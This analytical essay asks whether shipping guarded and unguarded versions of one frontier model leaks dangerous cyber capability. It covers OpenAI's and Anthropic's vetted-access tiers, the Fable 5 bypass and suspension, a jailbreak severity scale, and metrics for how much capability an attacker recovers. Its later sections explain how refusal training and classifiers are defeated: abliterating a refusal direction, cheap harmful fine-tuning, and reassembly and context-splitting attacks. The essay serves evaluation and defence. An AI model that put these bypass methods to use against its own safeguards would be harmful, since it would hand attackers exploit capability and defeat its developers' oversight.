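# Does shipping a guarded and an unguarded version of one model leak capability?

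## How one model comes to be shipped in two versions

Since early 2026, AI developers have offered some of their strongest language models in two versions. The guarded version goes to the public with all its safeguards on. The unguarded version goes to vetted users, mostly computer-security teams and a few biologists, with some of those safeguards lifted. Both versions often use the same underlying model, so the public version also has the dangerous capability, and only the safeguards prevent people from using it. How well the safeguards work depends partly on where they are in the system, and developers have put them in different places.

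A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Refusal training builds a guard into the weights by making the model decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a guard outside the weights, a separate system that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. Some products also have a router, which decides which model answers a request and can send a blocked request to a weaker fallback model.

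Jailbreaking and distillation are two common attacks on models. Jailbreaking means prompting a model in a way that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in a forbidden field. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models, but competitors can also distill them without permission.

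### Why developers split a model

In computer security, defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair a program or break into it. Later steps overlap too, since defenders also write exploits, programs that use a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious and that a repair closes it.

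Biology has the same difficulty. Adeno-associated viruses carry gene therapies into the body, and researchers want to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch post for its first such pair, Anthropic reports that its models predicted this better than systems dedicated to protein work, although it had not trained them for the task. It warns in the same passage that the ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

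A single set of safeguards for all users will block defenders if it is strict and help attackers if it is loose. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A developer can also restrict access to the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Project Glasswing. But that denies everyone else a model whose ordinary uses are mostly harmless. In Anthropic's early data on the guarded version that followed, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards that hand a request to a weaker model.

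Another of OpenAI's reasons was that it expected many providers to offer cyber-capable models soon, some with downloadable weights, and wanted defenders to have the best tools first. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. The case for two versions depends on that shift, and holds only if developers can tell defenders from attackers better by checking who users are than by reading their requests.

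### Three ways to make the pair

OpenAI moved first, launching a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber work. For most of the users it verified, OpenAI kept the same model and relaxed the safeguards on their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), classifiers block less of these users' defensive work, such as sorting reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking repairs, but still block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

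OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the second kind of pair on April 14. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by training GPT-5.4 further, so the public version and the one for vetted users have different weights. The extra training made the model less likely to refuse security work and added abilities such as analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI started with a limited release to security vendors, organisations and researchers.

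Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed on May 7. OpenAI illustrated the resulting three levels of access with an example in which a user makes two requests. The user first asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common web-programming library. On a default account, a classifier flags the chat, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. On a Trusted Access account, the model writes the demonstration. The user then asks for a test against a live target. The Trusted Access model declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and compromises a test service with it.

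A separately trained variant is not necessarily more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. So the public model already had most of the skill, and an outsider who got past its guard would have gained most of the capability that vetted users had.

Anthropic took the third way on June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, less than three months after Mythos Preview. The two have the same weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with them, describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 also has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would speed up frontier AI development.

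When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Developers who use the API get a block and a stated reason by default, but can choose to have a fallback model answer instead. The public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8 on the blocked subjects and practically the whole of Mythos 5 on everything else. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently across its cyber evaluations, and the company concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

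Describing only two versions is a simplification, since Anthropic lifts the safeguards field by field, and a user vetted in one field still has the public's safeguards in the other. Glasswing partners received the model with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic planned the reverse for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

### The pairs on offer now

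OpenAI merged its two approaches on August 10. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them the general model, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests from the public. Daybreak Red gives them a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on an evaluation of finding flaws and writing them up.

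OpenAI grades its models for dangerous capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first to be graded Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still released Astra to the public on September 3. The public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

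Astra also has a guard that is trained into the weights but varies by account. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained an adjustable refusal boundary into the model, which it tightens for users flagged as potentially high risk. The same weights can therefore refuse more or less depending on who is asking. OpenAI now applies fewer safeguards than the default to verified defenders and more to suspect users.

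The matching specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, appeared on November 5. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as an Astra model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. It went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow. OpenAI rates this model Critical too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 948 working exploits for known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools. Because this compares a new specialist with an older generalist, it doesn't measure how far GPT-6 Cyber is ahead of the Astra model already available to the public, which is the difference that matters for a leak.

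Anthropic suspended both models for a time in June and has continued to use one set of weights for them. It also extended the safeguards to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports in that model's system card that the safeguards match Fable 5's, except that every user may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, while searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more commonly need to do, stays blocked. Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos on September 1 and version 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the two as the same model "under the hood", with classifiers added to Fable.

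Google appears to have a tier of this kind as well. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most cyber-capable configuration requires separate access. It does not make clear whether Google separates the versions by classifiers, further training or user account.

### How unguarded the unguarded version is

The "unguarded" version still has its refusal training, because only the outside safeguards are lifted. Anthropic gave each model single harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Mythos 5, without the safeguards Anthropic adds at deployment, gave harmless responses to 97.09% of the requests, with a margin of 0.20 points. Fable 5, with its classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 active, scored 96.94%, with a margin of 0.21 points. The margins overlap,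 and the test showed no real difference between the two versions.

The test mostly measures the refusal training that both versions share. It covers many subjects, such as violence, that Fable's extra classifiers do not target.

A score of 97% does not make Mythos 5 fit for general release either. The requests were single, openly harmful messages, so they did not test whether a long conversation would weaken the model's refusals. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off ran arbitrary code in more than half of the 41 test environments. Refusal training that stops open requests for help with violence did not stop this kind of expert work, which a defender might also do.

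OpenAI's figures come from a test closer to the kinds of requests in dispute. It counted how often each version completed advanced security requests, including chaining several exploits together and bypassing a login.

| Version | How it differs from the public version | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | no difference: all safeguards on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | system-level safeguards off, same model | 2.0% |
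| GPT-5.5-Cyber | earlier model, trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | trained to refuse less and to do certain cyber tasks better | 95.0% |

Removing the outside safeguards from Sol raised the share of requests completed by half a percentage point. Further training produced nearly all of the overall increase, so the main guard on these requests was in the model's weights. Vetted security researchers had earlier complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which still left more than two-fifths of the requests undone.

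A model with a low completion rate can still be skilled, though. Sol through Daybreak Blue turned down 98% of one set of requests, but it was better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at building exploits in a controlled exercise, OpenAI's own run of ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. Anyone judging a release needs both refusal rates and capability scores, because refusal rates measure how a model responds to a certain style of request, and an attacker can use another style.

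Developers usually do not sell the least restricted version of a model. A helpful-only model is an internal version without refusal training, which developers use to learn what the model could do if it never refused. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe for dangerous uses, and for trials of how much the model helps people plan biological or chemical harm. Specialists from outside Anthropic also had access for this work. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, this version still showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform. Anthropic expected its dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the final Mythos 5, but did not directly compare their performance.

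Published test results can therefore refer to any of several forms of one model. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's newer model solved a simulated network called Zero Energy in all 12 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute ran the test with safeguards off, so the result measures what the model can do without the public version's guard. A member of the public who tried the same exercise would first have to get past that guard.

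### Four routes of escape

An attacker can use a jailbreak to get past the classifier or router and make the public version give answers the developer meant only for vetted users. Someone can also train another model on either version's answers, and that model may gain the ability without the safeguards. Comparing how the two versions respond to the same requests can show a person what the guard blocks and what it lets through. The unguarded version can also reach the wrong people through an insider, a stolen account or a theft of the weights.

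## Deciding what counts as a leak and measuring it

A developer with a dangerous new model can ship both a guarded and an unguarded version, ship only the guarded version to the public, give only the unguarded version to a few vetted users, or ship neither. All four options carry some risk, even shipping neither, because someone can steal the weights of an unreleased model. So when a developer ships both versions and a capability escapes from one of them, shipping both is not necessarily the cause.

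Let R be the expected harm from escaped capability under each option. The effect of the pairing itself is then:

R(both) − R(guarded only) − R(unguarded only) + R(neither)

The last term adds back the risk of shipping nothing, which both subtracted terms include and which would otherwise be subtracted twice. If the result is zero, the pair adds exactly as much risk as the two versions would add separately. The result is above zero if having two versions creates a new way to get at the capability, for example when someone with access to both compares their responses to learn what the guard blocks. It can also be below zero, since defenders who have their own version put less pressure on the developer to loosen the public one.

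Nobody can observe all four quantities, because a developer makes only one choice for each model, but comparing them helps to sort incidents. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would work just as well if Mythos 5 had no users, and a thief with a Glasswing partner's password could use Mythos 5 even if Fable 5 had never launched. The pairing causes neither leak, though a developer that ships both models takes on both risks.

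The most useful comparison for a developer depends on what it would ship anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic had already given a limited group access to Mythos Preview and was adding a public version, so most of the new risk was that outsiders would bypass the public version's safeguards. In February, OpenAI was shipping a public model anyway, and its new risk came from the accounts whose safeguards it relaxed.

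### Breaches and leaks

A guard can fail without giving away anything of value. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Someone whose prompt gets past the classifiers only for requests in this margin has breached the guard, but the help they obtain is probably harmless.

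Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy on finding software flaws. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It considers searching for easier flaws low-risk, and blocks much of that searching only as part of the margin. Whether a breach is also a leak therefore depends on what outsiders can already do.

A leak can also happen without a breach, when someone trains another model on answers that the guard correctly allowed.

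### The recovered share

The capability gap is the difference in score between the unguarded version and the best model an outsider can already use. The recovered share is the fraction of that gap that an attacker obtains:

recovered share = (attacker's score − best available model's score) / (unguarded score − best available model's score)

A share of 0 means the attacker did no better than someone using the best available model, and a share of 1 means the attacker obtained the unguarded version's whole advantage. A negative share, which can occur when a jailbreak degrades the model's work, counts as zero.

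Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test that can serve as a worked example. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and asked for an exploit that could read and copy a secret. Each model made five attempts per category against the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, did so in 8.8%.

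Suppose an attacker jailbreaks Fable 5 and gets working exploits in 20% of attempts. Opus 4.8 gets them in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, so the recovered share is (20 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8), or about 14%. In counts, Opus 4.8 produced 22 exploits, the attacker has 50 and Mythos 5 produced 221, so the attacker has gained 28 of the 199 exploits that separate the two models.

The gap between the models is much smaller on CyberGym, where a model receives a description of a known weakness in an open-source project and has to reproduce it, with one try at each of 1,507 tasks. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, so there is little capability to leak. An attacker who scored 80% would have recovered a third of the gap but solved only about 29 more tasks than Opus 4.8. Sampling error on a test of this size is about one percentage point, or 18% of the gap. On the Firefox test, it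 is about 2.5 points for an attacker who scores 20%, or 3% of the gap, though the true error is larger if attempts on the same crash tend to succeed or fail together.

The table includes two other tests. In ExploitBench, a model can earn up to 16 flags for steps from a first crash to running arbitrary code. In OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, a model has to find and exploit flaws in fully patched open-source software without hints.

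| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Score at which an attacker has half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 | 48.6% |
| ExploitBench: flags captured | 78% | 40% | 38 | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz: ability to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 | 25.3% |
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 | 81.0% |

The gap is widest where a model has to finish an attack. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often got partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a full exploit. Easier tasks cannot measure a leak, because an attacker who succeeds at them has only matched a public model. For its own red-teaming, Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. These tasks therefore test whether an attacker can get past the guard, but don't measure how much of the gap the attacker would recover.

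The "best available model" also depends on the attacker. Glasswing partners already had Mythos Preview, which scored 70.8% on the Firefox test, so the gap for one of their employees was only 17.6 points. For everyone else, the baseline rises as companies release better models. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that some of today's advanced capabilities may become commonplace defensive practice. A recovered share measured in June may therefore be too high by December.

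The share also doesn't measure the attacker's effort or the harm a single success can do. Even a very small share may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit for a popular browser.

### Which safeguards were on

The formula works only if all three scores come from comparable tests. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. It says it also turned them off for Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, but does not say whether they were off for the Firefox test or CyberGym. The public version of Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, and Anthropic directs people who need it for dual-use security work to a verification programme.

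If Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 with those safeguards off, an ordinary user might get fewer exploits from it than the 8.8% suggests. If the public safeguards stopped every attempt, the baseline would be zero, unless another public model did better, and the attacker who scored 20% would have recovered 23% of the gap instead of 14%.

The unguarded score also depends on how testers run the model. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.44 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 10.75 when the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early. Attackers can do this too. If testers try less hard than attackers do, they will underestimate the unguarded score, and the recovered share could exceed 1.

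Anthropic reports no cyber capability scores for Fable 5 and relies on the classifiers to hold the model to the level of Opus 4.8, though a classifier can fire late.

### What gets out before the block

Anthropic recorded when Fable 5's safeguards flagged the ExploitBench runs. The 410 episodes covered 41 flaws, with five attempts at each in each of two test modes. The safeguards flagged 407 episodes, but on average only after 27 turns out of a limit of 300, where a turn is one round in which the model acts and sees the result. Until the flag, the model doing the work has the full ability of Mythos 5.

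The user keeps whatever they received before a block. By turn 27 the model may have found the flaw, reproduced the crash and planned the next steps, and the user could give this work to a weaker model. The leak may still be small, since Opus 4.8 captured 5.56 flags on average without help, and the early steps are the ones it can do. Anthropic reports when runs were flagged but not how far the model had got by then, so the 407 cannot be converted into a recovered share. A tester could measure the leak by stopping each run when it is flagged, passing the work to a public model and checking whether that model scores better than it does from a fresh start.

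Some runs could also have been much longer than the 27-turn average. Nobody in this test was trying to avoid the classifiers, so the figure measures how they respond to an undisguised task.

### Amazon's report and the June suspension

Anthropic and the US government disagreed over the difference between a breach and a leak within days of Fable 5's launch on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, found a way past the model's cyber safeguards and wrote a report on it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

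Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then obtained repaired code and, after several manual steps, scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

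Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

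The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

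The Commerce Department's export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same evening. Vetted defenders therefore lost Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. No measure of leaked capability includes this downside of shipping the pair.

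Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic released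 the model knowing it could be jailbroken, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

Some of the distrust concerned who had access to Mythos, the unguarded version, and could have arisen without any public version. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

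Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. It was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

Anthropic responded by testing other models as a baseline. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Based on these results, the recovered share for the findings in Amazon's report is zero.

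But the tests do not show what else the bypass could have made Fable 5 do. If Haiku 4.5 can do a task, Fable 5's success at it does not show whether the bypass would also work for things that only Mythos 5 can do. The officials' claim covered everything the bypass made possible, while Anthropic's evidence covered only what it had produced so far. To test the officials' claim, someone would have to try the bypass on tasks where Mythos 5 is far ahead, such as the Firefox exploits.

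The officials' claim had less public support than Anthropic's. Their letter contained no specific technical details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the closest thing to an independent check, testing the safeguards from before and after the episode. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) still described the severity as contested.

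Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work, and that no guard could block it without making the model worse at repairing code. Her argument about that tradeoff is strong, but the work could still help attackers, who can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a repair, as Anthropic notes. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was.

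Others objected to how the government acted. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote use of a model. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told a House hearing in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

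The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an extra classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge jailbreaks. In early July it published a first draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

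| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models do as well | the output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | the technique works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is public or very easy to find |

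The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

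Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, to show how the rating of the same model behavior changes as the baseline moves. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it that month, so the capability gain would have been large if a jailbroken model had. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it.

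Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to repeat. Officials who believed the bypass gave access to all of Mythos 5's abilities would have scored it high on capability gain. With the scale, the two sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed the missing test to settle it.

### Weak points of the scale

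A score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so this single judgement can decide the whole result. The company whose model failed may make that judgement itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities, and proposes that an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintain the scale.

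Measuring against other companies' models can also hide a growing risk. If several developers release models with equally weak guards, each can point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as no gain. Every rating would stay at zero while the risk to the public grew with each release. The recovered share has the same fault, since its baseline is also whatever the public can already get. A government that wants to limit the total risk would need to track the baseline as well as each model's distance from it.

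Adding the scores can also hide a serious finding. A jailbreak with the highest capability gain would score zero for both breadth and discoverability if it worked on only one vulnerability and only a trusted reporter knew about it. Assessors can raise the resulting level, but then the rating depends on their discretion. The discoverability score can rise suddenly if someone publishes the technique.

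Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the jailbreak scale gives a technique the same rating whether the model is a customer-service chatbot or an agent with access to a company's live systems. The criticism comes from experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which similarly doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

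CNAS proposes four axes. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately. But a full exploit can take hundreds of turns, and a jailbreak that fails after a few may never reach the steps where Mythos 5 is far ahead.

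The draft also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology, where there is less openness about jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, but the programme for biological and other mass-casualty weapons is restricted. The scale rates only jailbreaks, so it doesn't cover a stolen Mythos 5 account or a model trained on Fable 5's permitted answers.

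## Choosing the guard: trained refusal or separate classifiers

The choice of guard determines whether a developer has to train a second model for vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, or can switch safeguards off for them, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. It also affects how easily outsiders can get past the guard and how often it blocks harmless work.

### How refusal training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict text and picks up dangerous knowledge along with the rest. Developers then train it to act as an assistant. Usually, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred answer more likely. When the request is for help with a weapon, the preferred answer is a refusal.

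A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), lowers the following quantity for each request x:

−log σ( β [ log( p(refusal | x) / p₀(refusal | x) ) − log( p(help | x) / p₀(help | x) ) ] )

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and p₀ is its value before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

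The model can therefore satisfy the formula without forgetting anything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues (2024) that DPO taught a model to avoid toxic output without removing the toxic knowledge, which jailbreaks could still reach.

They also cite an argument by Qi and colleagues (2024) that refusal training often takes a shortcut and mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product, with one factor for each token:

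p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model without refusal training starts to comply with a harmful request 90% of the time and, once it has started, finishes the answer 80% of the time. It then gives a full harmful answer 72% of the time. If refusal training cuts the first figure to 0.1% but doesn't change the second, the model gives a full answer only 0.08% of the time, or 900 times less often. But if a jailbreak gets the model past its opening words, it still finishes the answer 80% of the time.

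Refusal training is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and some developers sell it to customers as a service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though to a lesser extent, so a customer could damage the guard by accident.

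Arditi and colleagues found one reason for this fragility in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 chat models with downloadable weights, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single direction in that space. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing and left nearly all their other abilities intact, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests as well. The researchers needed access to the models' internals, which customers of a closed model don't have but someone who stole its weights would.

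All these models are now old, but newer evidence also suggests that refusal training is weak as the only guard. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against a Claude model that had refusal training but no classifiers. Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation in its own app improved the responses, but those instructions, like classifiers, are outside the weights.

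GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how far additional training can reduce a current model's refusals. But OpenAI had full access to the model and wanted that result, so this doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

### Two sets of weights

A developer that trains a separate permissive version has to store, protect and test two sets of weights, and a fix to one does not carry over to the other. The two versions can also develop different strengths, as Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber did, so vetted users have to choose between them.

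Each new general model also needs a new permissive version. GPT-6 Cyber came out nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic could launch Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together because the second version needed no further training.

Separate weights have some advantages. The developer can keep the permissive set on fewer machines, and a mistake in a customer's account settings cannot turn the public model into the permissive one. A thief who copied only the public weights would get a model that still refuses, although the experiments with older models suggest the thief could soon remove the refusals.

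Astra's adjustable refusal boundary removes the need for a second set of weights. But the public model's weights then include the permissive behaviour, and a jailbreak might bring it out.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic described its first large classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model generates training examples from the rules, and the developer trains classifiers on those examples. To cover a new threat, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples. Large collections of harmless text help reduce false alarms.

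The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop the answer partway through.

In Anthropic's tests, turning on both classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system also held up through most of the thousands of hours of red-teaming, although participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

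*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers got past the input classifier with requests whose harmful content was clear only after the model had pieced it together. They got past the output classifier with answers that looked harmless without the question.

These attacks made the model less capable. Without an attack, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. It scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. An attacker who defeats a classifier this way may therefore get much less than the unguarded version offers, but the difference between the two attacks suggests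 that others could preserve more of the model's capability.

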